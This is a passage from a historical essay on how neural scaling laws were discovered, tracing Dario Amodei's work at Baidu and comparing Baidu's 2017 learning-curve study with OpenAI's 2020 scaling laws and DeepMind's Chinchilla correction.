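Amodei was new to machine learning when he applied to Baidu. He had studied the retina for his doctorate at Princeton and proteins around tumours at Stanford. According to Big Technology, Baidu's team did not know what to do with a biologist's application until Diamos read code Amodei had written at Stanford and urged the others to hire him. Amodei started in November 2014.

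Amodei had probably left Baidu by the end of 2015, around the time that *Deep Speech 2* appeared. Big Technology reports that he spent ten months at Google Brain and joined OpenAI in 2016, which puts his arrival at Google between March 2015 and February 2016. In *Building Anthropic*, a conversation among the company's founders that Anthropic published, a former journalist recalls trying to interview him at a conference in 2015 and dealing with Google's press office.

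Big Technology links Amodei's departure to fights inside Baidu over control of the lab's technology, after which many researchers left and the lab fell apart. The collapse must have been gradual, because Diamos's group was still measuring learning curves in 2017. Around the time Amodei left, Elon Musk invited him to a dinner with Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, who founded OpenAI with Musk soon afterwards. Amodei had doubts about OpenAI and went to Google first.

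### What he tried at Baidu

Amodei described his experiments to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2023. He added layers to the recurrent network, trained it for longer, watched how long it took to overfit, and added new data while repeating each example fewer times. The results followed "very consistent patterns". He credited the discovery partly to his assignment, which was simply to build the best speech recogniser possible with plenty of data and GPUs. He said a postdoc would have been expected to invent something clever and new.

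These experiments overlap with the two sweeps in *Deep Speech 2*, but Amodei also remembers varying the training time, which OpenAI later measured as well.

Amodei does not claim to have found a law at Baidu. "I didn't measure things precisely in those days," he says in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei* (2024), adding that he and his colleagues had only an "informal sense" that more data, larger models and longer training helped. He is listed first on *Deep Speech 2*, but the names are in alphabetical order, and Diamos credits the sweeps to Jesse Engel. The paper is good evidence of what the lab had measured by December 2015, but not of what Amodei himself had measured.

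In the same 2024 interview, Amodei compares scaling to a chemical reaction whose ingredients are network size, training time and data. If any one runs out, the reaction stops. The comparison fits Baidu's small speech networks, which stopped improving after a few hundred hours of audio. However, OpenAI had measured the same effect before the interview, so he may have based the comparison more on that later work than on what he saw in speech.

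### From speech to other tasks

At first Amodei thought the pattern might be limited to speech recognition. He told Patel that he began to see it as general after meeting Sutskever, shortly before OpenAI started. One of the first things Sutskever told him was that the models "just want to learn". Amodei took this to mean that a network will improve if it has good data, enough capacity and a setup that doesn't make its calculations numerically unstable.

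Sutskever had his own reasons for thinking so. He was one of the three creators of AlexNet, the large image classifier that in 2012 persuaded many researchers, including Amodei, that deep learning worked. Amodei said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that Sutskever may have been the first to believe in scaling, so the belief was probably present at OpenAI from the beginning, before anyone from Baidu could have brought it. The evidence for the conversation is thin, since it consists of Amodei's memory of a remark made about eight years earlier.

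After joining OpenAI, Amodei saw the same pattern in robotics and in systems that learned to play the video game Dota 2. Many people regarded robotics as a counterexample because robots have little data to learn from. Amodei thought they were mistaking a shortage of data for a failure of scaling, and that the usual pattern held within the available data.

GPT-1 convinced Amodei about language. Alec Radford at OpenAI had trained this transformer to predict the next word of a text, and with a little further training, called fine-tuning, it could do other language tasks. Amodei told Patel that this made a language model "halfway to everywhere". Language models also had a lot of room to grow. He told the Lex Fridman Podcast that models of the time trained on one to eight GPUs, while trillions of words of text were available.

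Baidu's learning curves had little influence on this reasoning. Language had the shallowest slopes of the four domains in the 2017 study, so on those figures alone, images or speech would have looked like better investments. Amodei was impressed by how many different abilities a model could acquire by learning to predict text, which a plot of cross-entropy against data does not show.

His accounts of when he became convinced differ by several years:

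| Account | What he remembers |
|---|---|
| Patel, 2023 | The view formed gradually from 2014 to 2017, and GPT-1 confirmed it |
| Amodei and Midha, 2023 | GPT-2, in 2019, gave him confidence that the trend would hold |
| Lex Fridman Podcast, 2024 | It "clicked" in 2017, when he first saw results from GPT-1 |
| CFR, 2025 | He and a group at OpenAI recognised scaling laws in 2019 and 2020 |
| Patel, 2026 | He had the hypothesis in 2017, but "first saw the scaling" in 2019 and put the odds at 50% |

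The second entry comes from *Improving AI*, a conversation with an investor (Amodei and Midha, 2023), and the fourth from a Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) event, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. Some of the differences disappear if Amodei was answering different questions. He could have noticed in 2015 that larger speech networks work better, decided in 2017 that this is true of most tasks, and still been unsure in 2019 whether it would lead to AI that matches the best human experts, which is roughly what the 50% referred to. OpenAI published GPT-1 only in 2018, but Amodei worked there and could have seen results earlier. Even so, anyone who heard only the CFR account would conclude that scaling laws began at OpenAI, because Amodei leaves Baidu out of it.

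### The "Big Blob of Compute" memo

Amodei wrote down his view in a memo called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". He described it in a second interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026). Its claim was that clever new methods matter much less than researchers think, and that progress depends on a few basic factors. He thought he had listed seven:

- the amount of computation
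- the quantity of data
- the quality and breadth of the data
- the length of training
- an objective that can keep improving the model as it grows, such as predicting the next word or winning a game
- two factors, which he described together, that keep the numbers inside the network stable

Amodei dated the memo to 2017, but also said that GPT-1 had just come out, which would put it in mid-2018. The earlier date fits better with his memory that Rich Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson*, which made a similar argument, followed "a couple years later", since Sutton published it in March 2019. If 2017 is right, Amodei wrote the memo in the same year that his former colleagues were finishing their study. Another founder in the Anthropic conversation gives some support for the memo's existence. He recalls Amodei explaining AI to him before they worked together, "probably" including the big blob of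 compute.

Several items could have come from the speech lab, which had spent much of its effort on computation and data and had used batch normalization for numerical stability. The breadth of the data is an exception, because Baidu's random shards all had the same mix of material and could not show what a broader mix would do. Amodei attributes that lesson to OpenAI's language models. GPT-1 had trained on a narrow range of fiction, and getting better at fiction did not help it much with other kinds of text. He told Patel that the models began to generalize only with GPT-2, which trained on web pages that Reddit users had linked to.

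As Amodei describes it, the memo also made a broader and less precise claim than the 2017 study. Hestness and colleagues gave exponents for six networks and did not discuss general intelligence. The memo covered far more, including games and robots, but Amodei mentions no exponents or formulas in it. A reader could have tested the Baidu study by training a network on twice the data, but it would have been much harder to say what result would refute the memo.

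### The colleagues who stayed, and those who moved later

The continuity within Baidu is well documented. Diamos, Sharan Narang and Heewoo Jun are authors of both *Deep Speech 2* and the 2017 study, and Hestness and colleagues cite the earlier paper for its power-law improvements in word error. No comparable paper trail leads from that study to OpenAI's first measurements. Author lists do show that several people who had worked at Baidu later worked on scaling elsewhere:

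| Researcher | Work at Baidu | Later work on scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | *Deep Speech 2*, 2015 | OpenAI's two scaling-law papers, January and October 2020 |
| Rewon Child | A speech-recognition paper, 2017 | OpenAI's first scaling-law paper, January 2020 |
| Heewoo Jun | *Deep Speech 2* and the 2017 study | OpenAI's second scaling-law paper, October 2020 |
| Erich Elsen | *Deep Speech 2* | DeepMind's Chinchilla paper, 2022 |

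Jun is the most direct link, as the only author of the 2017 study who also co-wrote either of OpenAI's papers. But Jun co-wrote the second, which extended the method to images, video and other data nine months after the first had established it for language. Child co-wrote the first paper but, according to its statement of contributions, helped develop the fast transformer software used in the experiments, while other people led the research. Elsen's move cannot explain how the idea reached OpenAI, because the Chinchilla paper was a response to OpenAI's results.

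Any of them could have told colleagues about Baidu's findings informally, and author lists would not show it. The findings could also spread without anyone changing jobs. In the Anthropic conversation, the former journalist recalls printing out research papers to read at home, including Amodei's from Baidu, and thinking that "something completely crazy is happening here". He left journalism for AI in 2016.

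### Diamos's version

Diamos told Nutanix that his group understood the implications of its discovery and that Amodei in particular "really got it". Diamos said Amodei took the finding and "went on to put it into GPT-2", which OpenAI then kept scaling up.

Amodei had left Baidu about two years before the paper appeared. Diamos's account makes it sound as though he was there throughout, because it mentions him after describing the year of replication, the paper and the group's later attempts to explain the result. If Amodei took a finding with him, it was the one about speech.

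The core of his claim is still plausible. Amodei has said repeatedly that he first saw the pattern at Baidu, and he was later able to act on it. Big Technology reports that OpenAI gave him 50% to 60% of its computing power for GPT-3, a model about a hundred times as large as GPT-2.

On the Big Technology Podcast (2025), Amodei gave a different reason for building the large models. He said that GPT-2 and GPT-3 grew out of work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. He and others had developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. The method did not work on GPT-1, which other people at OpenAI had built, because the model was too small. Amodei and his colleagues therefore scaled up the language models to have something capable enough to train this way. A founder in the Anthropic conversation gives the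 same explanation.

The two accounts are compatible, because a motive for wanting a better model doesn't explain why anyone would expect a larger one to be better. Baidu's results may have contributed to that expectation, but they were not the only possible source. Sutskever already believed in scaling, and by the time OpenAI committed half its computing power to GPT-3, it could see how much GPT-2 had improved on GPT-1. It is reasonable to credit Baidu with shaping what Amodei believed when he arrived at OpenAI, but the evidence does not show that GPT-2 was an application of Baidu's discovery.

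### How OpenAI's own measurements began

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* credits Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish with leading the research, and its statement of contributions says that Amodei "provided guidance throughout the project". Kaplan was a physics professor at Johns Hopkins University who had known Amodei for years.

Kaplan (2025), in *Scaling and the Road to Human-Level AI*, traces the work to "the dumbest possible question". Throughout the 2010s he had heard that big data was important, so he wanted to know how big the data should be and how much it helped. People had also noticed that larger models did better, and he asked how much better. He recalls that when eminent AI researchers told him learning converges exponentially, he asked whether they were sure it was not a power law. He does not mention Baidu, and attributes his approach to his training in physics, where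 one looks for the largest trends and then tries to make them precise.

Baidu's researchers had already asked nearly the same question and published an answer. It is not surprising that Kaplan asked it again, since it is an obvious question for a physicist and statistical physicists had asked it too in the early 1990s. He may also have got some of the idea from Amodei without knowing where it came from. In the Anthropic conversation, Amodei recalls that he never explicitly tried to recruit Kaplan to AI, but kept showing him results to make the point that the models were very general, until Kaplan agreed. If Baidu influenced the 2020 measurements, it most likely did so through Amodei, who passed on the belief that there was a trend worth measuring.

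The project also had a different motive from Baidu's, which had been commercial. According to the Anthropic conversation, the work took place in the safety team that Amodei had started at OpenAI. The team thought that forecasting AI progress would help persuade people to take safety seriously.

Several features of *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* suggest that its methods did not come from Baidu. The paper uses "learning curve" to mean the loss during a single training run, a usage that Hestness and colleagues warn against in a footnote. Most of its runs share one batch size and one number of training steps, whereas Baidu searched for new settings on each shard. One of its main tools came from a 2018 OpenAI study by McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei of how large a batch can get before further increases stop speeding up training.

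The OpenAI team knew about the Baidu study by the time it published its own paper, which cites the study among related work. The citation does not show whether Kaplan and McCandlish had read the study before they started measuring or came across it afterwards. Amodei's later comments do not make this clear either. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that the early 2020 paper "first showed" the scaling law, for language, although Baidu had published power laws for two kinds of language model just over two years earlier.

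## 2020–2022: OpenAI's scaling laws compared with Baidu's

Baidu's composite curves gave error as a function of data alone, and each point required a search for the right network. *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (Rosenfeld et al., 2019), which appeared four months before OpenAI's first paper on the subject, fitted error as a single function of data and network size. OpenAI then added computation as a third variable, and the advice it drew from its curves differed from Baidu's.

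### One formula for data and size

Rosenfeld and colleagues used six image datasets and three collections of text. For each one they repeatedly halved the data, changed the network's size in steps of four, and trained 42 to 49 combinations of the two. With the data fixed, error fell as a power law in network size and then levelled off at a value that depended on the data. With the size fixed, the same happened as the data grew. A simple sum has both properties:

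e = a/n^x + b/p^y + c

Here n is the amount of data, p is the number of parameters, c stands for irreducible error and the other letters are constants. To include the plateau where a network can only guess, they converted e into the actual error with

error = g × e / √(e² + η²)

where g is the error of guessing. When e is much larger than the constant η, the error is close to g. When e is small, the error is proportional to e. This one formula therefore covers all three regions in Baidu's sketch of a learning curve.

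Rosenfeld and colleagues also used the formula to predict the error of larger runs from smaller ones. They fitted it to ImageNet runs with at most a sixteenth of the full network size and an eighth of the images, and its predictions for the larger runs were off by 4.5% on average. They kept every training setting constant, which avoided the compute-intensive searches that Baidu had needed at large scale but may have distorted the slopes.

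The fitted floors are less reliable than the predictions. For WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, the fitted constants put the minimum possible loss at about 3 nats per word. DeepMind's Chinchilla later reached a perplexity of 7.16 on that collection, or about 2 nats. Some test text may have leaked into Chinchilla's training data, but the gap is large. The floor probably resulted from the small networks and the 100 million words used in the experiment rather than from English itself.

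The formula also gives the cheapest way to reach a given error. If computation is proportional to n × p, the minimum lies where p^y grows in proportion to n^x, so that

p ∝ C^(x/(x+y))

where C is computation. Rosenfeld and colleagues derived the condition but did not work out the resulting exponents. Their constants give 0.57 for WikiText-103 and 0.55 for ImageNet, meaning that network and data should grow at nearly the same rate. Two much smaller text collections give 0.70 and 0.82. DeepMind would reach a similar rule in 2022 with far larger networks.

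### OpenAI's three power laws

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, which Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and eight colleagues published in January 2020, concentrates on one task, predicting the next token of text, and one design, the Transformer. The models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion and learned from a dataset of about 23 billion tokens of web text. The parameter counts exclude the embedding, a table that converts each of 50,257 possible tokens into numbers, because the results for networks of different depths then fell on a single line when plotted against parameter count.

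The OpenAI team fitted a power law relating the loss to each of three quantities, with the other two large enough not to limit the loss.

| Limiting quantity | Exponent of the loss | Range of the fit | Cut in loss for ten times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | −0.076 | Six orders of magnitude | 16% |
| Data | −0.095 | Over two orders of magnitude | 20% |
| Computation | −0.050 | Eight orders of magnitude | 11% |

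OpenAI produced the data curve by training a single network of about 700 million parameters on subsets of the text, stopping each run when the test loss no longer fell. Because it came from a single network, the curve resembles Baidu's 2015 speech sweep more than Baidu's composite curves of 2017.

OpenAI's exponent of −0.095 is almost identical to Baidu's for characters and steeper than Baidu's −0.066 for words. The match with characters is probably a coincidence. OpenAI's analysis assumes that changing the vocabulary only multiplies the loss by a constant, which would not change the exponent. Baidu's word and character exponents differ, although its two sets of models differed in more than their vocabulary.

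The team combined the laws for data and parameters into one formula:

loss = [(p₀/p)^0.74 + n₀/n]^0.103

The fitted constants p₀ and n₀ are 6.4 × 10^13 parameters and 1.8 × 10^13 tokens. With unlimited text, the formula gives a loss of 2.32 nats per token for a network with a billion parameters. Limiting the text to 22 billion tokens raises that loss by 2%, and limiting it to 2.2 billion raises it by 13%. The fit was excellent except on the smallest subset, about 20 million tokens, where one pass through the data took only 40 parameter updates.

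OpenAI's formula, unlike that of Rosenfeld and colleagues, has no floor. The OpenAI team saw no flattening in its data but noted that the curves must flatten eventually, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The other kinds of curve it tried, including a logarithm, fitted visibly worse. Baidu had not published such a comparison.

### Train large and stop early

OpenAI's most influential result came from another formula, which gives the loss after a number of parameter updates, S, when data are unlimited:

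loss = (p₀/p)^0.077 + (2,100/S)^0.76

The constant p₀ is slightly different here. The part of the loss that depends on training time falls quickly, while the part that depends on network size falls very slowly. Training a network close to its final loss therefore takes many updates for a small gain. A larger network can reach the same loss long before its own loss levels off.

According to this formula, the most efficient run stops when the loss is about 10% above the value it would eventually reach. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* compares this with the more usual practice of training to within about 2% of that value. To reach the same loss, the efficient run uses a network 2.7 times as large but 7.7 times fewer updates, which cuts computation by 65%.

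As the budget grows, the best size then follows

p ∝ C^0.73

and the data grow only as C^0.27. A billion times as much computation would go into a network nearly four million times as large, trained on about 270 times as much text. Most of the extra text would go into larger batches, so the number of updates would hardly change. The paper's discussion states that "big models may be more important than big data". Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, write that the rule influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models.

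### Baidu and OpenAI side by side

| | Baidu, 2017 | OpenAI, January 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Translation, language, images, speech | Language |
| Networks | Recurrent networks and ResNets | Transformers, with some LSTMs for comparison |
| What varied | Data, with a search for the best size | Size, data, updates and batch size |
| Computation | A cost to project from the curves | A variable with its own exponent |
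| Range of data for language | 400-fold | About 1,000-fold |
| Largest network | 193 million parameters, for speech | 1.5 billion parameters |
| Training settings | Searched again for most shards | Mostly one batch size and schedule |
| Advice | Compare designs on small data, then grow data and network | Train very large networks and stop early |

The most important difference is in how the two companies treated computation. Baidu asked how much data and compute it would take to reach a chosen accuracy, whereas OpenAI asked how to use a fixed amount of compute, which is closer to the decision a lab faces once it has bought its chips.

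The two labs largely agreed that a network's shape had little effect on its loss. When the OpenAI team changed a transformer's depth and width but held the parameter count fixed, the loss changed by only a few per cent. A network with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of one with 48 narrower layers. Baidu had found that doubling an LSTM's depth changed its loss by about 1.5%.

OpenAI's comparison of transformers and LSTMs gave less support to Baidu's claim that good designs differ by a constant factor. LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a 1,024-token passage as well as transformers did, but fell behind on later ones. Baidu trained its language models on much shorter passages, so its experiments were unlikely to reveal such a difference, even between recurrent designs.

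In October 2020, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers to predict images, video, paired images and text, and solutions to mathematical problems (*Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*). In all four domains, the loss followed a power law plus a constant as network size and computation grew. Baidu had used a different kind of network and often a different error measure for each domain. Henighan and colleagues used transformers and cross-entropy throughout, so differences between their curves are better evidence about the data than differences between Baidu's.

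OpenAI also trained image-generating networks further to classify ImageNet pictures. Classification error kept falling smoothly as the networks grew, even where the loss on generating images had levelled off. Larger networks can therefore improve in ways that matter for another task even when the original loss has nearly reached its floor.

### The disagreement over data and size

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* describes Baidu's papers of 2017 and 2019 as perhaps the closest earlier work, and notes one conflict with them. The size of Baidu's best word models grew as n^0.69, where n is the amount of training data, so data had to grow faster than the network. OpenAI found that data could grow more slowly than the network, as p^0.74, where p is the number of parameters. A network eight times as large would need about 20 times the data under Baidu's rule and about five times under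 OpenAI's.

The results conflict partly because Baidu and OpenAI asked different questions. Baidu removed most regularization and looked for the network size with the lowest validation error on each shard. OpenAI's formula has no such size, because in that formula a larger network always has a lower loss on the same data. OpenAI's p^0.74 rule gives the amount of text needed to keep the loss within about 2% of its value with unlimited text.

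OpenAI also protected its networks against overfitting more than Baidu did, by using dropout and stopping training early. This probably let OpenAI enlarge its networks further on the same data than Baidu could. OpenAI did not vary the dropout strength, and warned that better regularization might change its results.

OpenAI's two rules also conflicted. If a network reads each token only once, efficient training makes its dataset grow only as about C^0.27, where C is training computation, but avoiding overfitting would require the dataset to grow as C^0.54. The OpenAI team calculated that its laws would have to break down at around a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, give or take a factor of ten, and after about 8.6 × 10^23 operations. The team described this point as many orders of magnitude away, but DeepMind's Gopher used two thirds of that computation in 2021.

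### DeepMind's correction

Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind repeated the allocation study in 2022 with more than 400 transformers, which had 70 million to 16 billion parameters and trained on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They used three methods to estimate how the best model size grows with computation.

| Method | Exponent for parameters |
|---|---|
| Find the lowest loss at each amount of computation across all training curves | 0.50 |
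| Fix nine computation budgets and vary the network's size within each | 0.49 |
| Fit one formula for loss to all the runs | 0.46 |

The last method used the same sum of terms as Rosenfeld and colleagues, without the conversion for guessing. Hoffmann and colleagues gave its exponent a range of 0.454 to 0.455, which is very narrow for a fit to a few hundred runs. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues partly reconstructed the data and disputed the reported ranges. Their refitted constants give an exponent of 0.51, closer to those from the other two methods.

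The new rule was tested in practice by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took the same computation as training Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla answered 67.6% of questions correctly on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, compared with 60.0% for Gopher. It did better in 51 of the subjects and worse in four. These were the only two comparable runs at that scale, but the new rule predicted the result and the old rule did not.

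*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives a method for estimating how much computation a poor allocation wastes. Assuming DeepMind's formula is correct, the method calculates the loss that the allocation would reach, then how much computation the best allocation would need to reach the same loss. For Gopher's predicted loss, the best allocation would need about half the computation Gopher used with the refitted constants, and about a third with the original ones.

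Chinchilla's ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb, whereas GPT-3 had used fewer than two. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that 20 is best only for a fixed training budget. Developers now often train smaller networks on far more text because a smaller network costs less to run.

### Why OpenAI's exponent was too high

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed OpenAI's learning-rate schedule. Training runs usually end with a gradual reduction in the learning rate, which lowers the loss. OpenAI had spread this reduction over about 130 billion tokens in every run and measured losses along the way. A network that had seen only 10 billion tokens therefore had a higher loss than it would have had if its schedule had ended there. This made short runs, and so small amounts of data, seem less useful than they were.

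Porian and colleagues tested that explanation by reproducing OpenAI's setup and correcting it in stages, using over 900 training runs. They began from an exponent of 0.88, which OpenAI had measured before adjusting for batch size. The adjustment had brought it down to 0.73. These are their results on RefinedWeb, a large collection of web text:

| Stage | Exponent for parameters |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's setup, reproduced | 0.84 |
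| Count the computation in the final layer | 0.71 |
| Shorten the warm-up for smaller networks | 0.60 |
| End each schedule at the run's own budget | 0.57 |
| Tune the optimizer for each size, with a constant learning rate | 0.50 |

The schedule had only a small effect on the exponent, and the last stage matched DeepMind's result with no reduction in the learning rate. Reducing the learning rate still lowered the loss, but by similar amounts at different sizes, so the best allocation changed little.

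The final layer converts the network's internal values into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Leaving it out understates computation by about 10% for the larger networks and 90% for the smallest. Suppose the true size grows 100-fold and computation 10,000-fold, which is an exponent of 0.5. If only a tenth of the smallest network's size and computation is counted, but nine tenths of the largest's, the measured growth is 900-fold in size and 90,000-fold in computation, and the exponent appears to be 0.60.

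OpenAI trained networks of every size with a warm-up of 3,000 updates, or about 1.6 billion tokens, during which the learning rate rose from near zero. Small networks had to train for longer than they otherwise needed just to finish the warm-up. At larger computing budgets this was no longer a constraint, and nearly all the additional computation could go into larger networks, so the best network size seemed to grow faster with computation than it should. OpenAI's large batches also put small networks at a disadvantage, because they left them only a few hundred updates.

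Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached much the same conclusion about counting parameters by a different method. By their estimate, embeddings make up about 83% of a network with a million other parameters, but under 5% of one with a billion. They took DeepMind's formula, removed the embeddings from the count and simulated networks of the sizes that OpenAI had used. This gave an exponent of 0.74 to 0.78, close to OpenAI's 0.73. When they trained five tiny networks, the exponent was 0.49 with all parameters counted and 0.74 without the embeddings.

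The two studies disagree on how much of the gap the counting explains, partly because one started from 0.88 and the other from 0.73. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) repeats the three causes Porian and colleagues identified: counting, warm-up and optimizer tuning. *Agentic Large Language Models* still gives the older explanation, that OpenAI used losses from unfinished training runs.

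The studies also seemed to disagree on how fast loss falls with computation. OpenAI's exponent was about −0.05, while DeepMind's formula implies −0.16 to −0.18. Most of this difference arises because DeepMind's exponent describes only the loss above the formula's floor. Pearce and Song simulated data from DeepMind's formula, again excluding embeddings and using OpenAI's model sizes, and fitted a curve without a floor. They got an exponent of about −0.07. Baidu's word models, converted to computation and also without a floor, give −0.039.

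### Where Baidu's rule falls

Baidu's size exponents and OpenAI's rule about overfitting can both be converted to powers of computation by assuming, as before, that computation is proportional to parameters times data.

| Rule | Parameters | Data | Growth for 1,000 times the computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu, two-layer word models | C^0.41 | C^0.59 | 17 times the parameters, 60 times the data |
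| Baidu, character models with Adam | C^0.48 | C^0.52 | 27 and 36 times |
| OpenAI, avoiding overfitting | C^0.57 | C^0.43 | 53 and 19 times |
| OpenAI, efficient training | C^0.73 | C^0.27 | 155 and 6.5 times |
| DeepMind, efficient training | C^0.50 | C^0.50 | 32 and 32 times |

Baidu's word models are much closer to DeepMind's rule than OpenAI's efficient-training rule is. Baidu's character models are closer still, and they used Adam, as most of OpenAI's runs did. Hoffmann and colleagues saw signs that the best model size grows more slowly at high compute budgets, which would move the exponent further towards Baidu's.

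Hestness and colleagues at Baidu retuned their networks for most shards and observed that smaller training sets often need smaller batches. This probably made them less likely to handicap their small networks the way OpenAI did.

There is also a mathematical reason why a search for the best network on a fixed dataset might give the right exponent for a fixed budget. Rosenfeld and colleagues used their formula to calculate the network size beyond which more parameters barely reduce the error on a given dataset. That size grows as n^(x/y), as the most efficient size does. Baidu's best sizes may have been close to this limit, since validation loss changed little once a network was large enough.

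But the two sizes can differ greatly even when they grow at the same rate. If the largest useful network is the one whose error from limited size is a tenth of its error from limited data, DeepMind's refitted constants make it several hundred times as large as the most efficient network. Baidu's 2019 figures imply that the best word model for roughly a billion words has about a billion parameters, or one word per parameter, while Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter correspond to about 14 words. A lab that followed Baidu's sizes would have built networks much too large for its budget, even though the exponent was nearly right.

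The comparison with OpenAI is also less favourable to Baidu when both rules are for a limited dataset. OpenAI's rule for avoiding overfitting gives an exponent of 0.57, about as far above 0.50 as Baidu's 0.41 is below it.

The exponent of 0.41 assumes the same number of passes over the data at every size. If larger networks need proportionally fewer updates, as Baidu's later experiments suggested, the same word models give an exponent of 0.69, close to OpenAI's 0.73.

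## 2017–2026: Why the paper drew little notice, and how credit was later assigned

Baidu's 2017 paper had readers from the start, but most early coverage treated it as advice for managers. Scaling became a central subject of AI research only after OpenAI's paper of January 2020, which had much in common with Baidu's. Comparing the two helps test explanations for the first paper's reception, because a feature they share cannot by itself explain why only one became famous.

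### A preprint and its first readers

The Baidu team released the study as a preprint, which is posted online without waiting for peer review. dblp, an index of computer-science publications, lists no conference or journal version. It does list both a preprint and a version from the speech conference Interspeech for another 2017 paper by Hestness and Baidu colleagues, on recognising spoken keywords with small networks. The index leaves out rejected submissions, so it cannot show whether the team submitted the scaling study to a conference. OpenAI's paper also appeared only as a preprint, so the lack of a conference version was probably not the main reason the Baidu study drew little notice.

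Baidu's announcement, as copied on ETF Trends, said the company hoped the findings would "spark a broader conversation in the deep learning community". Stephen Merity, a language-model researcher, noticed the paper that same December and estimated that its experiments would cost about $2 million on Amazon's cloud service. That is roughly $4.60 per GPU-hour for 50 years of GPU time, or about 438,000 hours. Few university groups could have afforded to repeat the study, which may have slowed follow-up work.

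The Morning Paper, a blog that summarised computer-science research, gave the study its warmest early review in March 2018. The reviewer called it "really wonderful" and thought it could affect some companies' strategies. The main lesson the reviewer drew was commercial, that an AI team should find a model that fits its problem on a small dataset before it pays for a large one, just as a startup should find a product that customers want before it expands.

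Much of the other early coverage came from this one post, so counting each piece as a separate sign of interest would exaggerate the paper's reach. KDnuggets, a data-science site, reprinted the post in May 2018, and Linux.com published its opening with a link to the rest. Aidoc, a company that makes AI software for radiologists, mentioned it in *New Evidence Points to a Potentially Superior Deep Learning Project Management Strategy*, which drew lessons for running projects.

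The post also passed on a mistake by giving Baidu's formula as a power law plus a constant, with an exponent usually between −0.07 and −0.35. Baidu had fitted the constant only to its translation curves for fixed-size models, and the exponents in that range come from composite curves without one. The post also said that more data would put a team on an "exponential" path of improvement, until a reader objected. Exponential improvement would mean that each additional million examples cut the error by the same percentage. The KDnuggets copy has the corrected sentence but keeps the misleading formula.

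### What the two papers shared

The Baidu paper may have drawn little notice because it set no record. Its method practically ruled one out, since the team trained existing designs on only part of the data, at most 40% of the Billion Word dataset and 62% of ImageNet. The word models also used a small vocabulary, so nobody could compare their loss directly with published results. A researcher looking for the best score or a new network would have found neither, but the same was true of OpenAI's paper.

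The main finding may also have seemed obvious. Hestness and colleagues write in their abstract that it is "widely believed" that larger training sets and models improve accuracy, and one conference reviewer of *Deep Speech 2* had already been unsurprised that more data helped. The regularity of the improvement was new, but a reader could easily miss it. This objection, too, would apply to OpenAI's paper.

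The shallow slopes for language may have discouraged Baidu's readers, but they do not distinguish its paper from OpenAI's. Hestness and colleagues wrote that language models would need "significantly more data to significantly improve accuracy". A main point of the announcement on ETF Trends was that real models learn more slowly than theory suggests. In OpenAI's fit, ten times the computation cut the loss by only 11%, compared with the 9% that Baidu's exponents imply for two-layer word models.

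Baidu and OpenAI drew different conclusions from similar slopes. Baidu's researchers wrote that the gains in language could be "immense" if someone found a way to make the curve steeper, which suggests looking for better methods. OpenAI accepted the slope as it was and recommended very large networks.

| Feature | Baidu, December 2017 | OpenAI, January 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Record on a benchmark | No | No |
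| New network design | No | No |
| Conference or journal version | None listed | None |
| Slope for language | Shallow | Shallow |
| Networks for language | Recurrent | Mostly transformers |
| Advice on spending a fixed amount of computation | No | Yes |
| Very large model from the same lab within months | No | GPT-3 |

OpenAI's readers also had a better idea of what a lower loss meant in practice. Cross-entropy measures how well a model predicts text, but it gives little sense of what the model can do. By then many people had seen GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, write fairly coherent passages, whereas nobody reading Baidu's curves in 2017 had such an example. Even Amodei, who had watched speech recognisers improve at Baidu, told Midha that GPT-2 was what gave him confidence that the trend would hold.

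### A field that preferred new methods

Until the 2020s, most researchers looked for progress through changes in architecture, according to Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025). This preference was older than Baidu's lab. In his newsletter, Andrew Ng (2024, *Focus on the Future, Learn From the Past*) recalls that around 2008 Yoshua Bengio, a leading figure in deep learning, advised him to work on inventing algorithms and not to bet on scaling. Ng was recalling a conversation from some 16 years earlier, and the story reflects well on his judgement, but it agrees with other accounts.

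Baidu's paper may have put off researchers who preferred to work on new architectures, though this is a guess. It described advances in architecture as dependent on "unreliable epiphany" and reported that better designs only moved the learning curve down, which implied that years of work on architectures had left the slope unchanged.

There is better evidence that published curves did not persuade even sympathetic readers. In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), Gwern Branwen argued for the idea that simple networks become more intelligent mainly by growing. He knew the scaling papers, but other large language models of the time had led him to think that the curves were starting to bend and that growth beyond about 100 billion parameters might be hard to justify. The results of GPT-3, which has 175 billion, surprised him.

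Branwen also reports that GPT-3 met "remarkably little interest from researchers" when OpenAI announced it in May 2020. He wrongly predicted that few organisations would change their approach because of it. If a model 117 times as large as GPT-2 could attract so little interest, it is less surprising that Baidu's preprint did too. Branwen was an advocate who thought the field was making a serious mistake, so he may have exaggerated its indifference.

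### Recurrent networks and an audience of engineers

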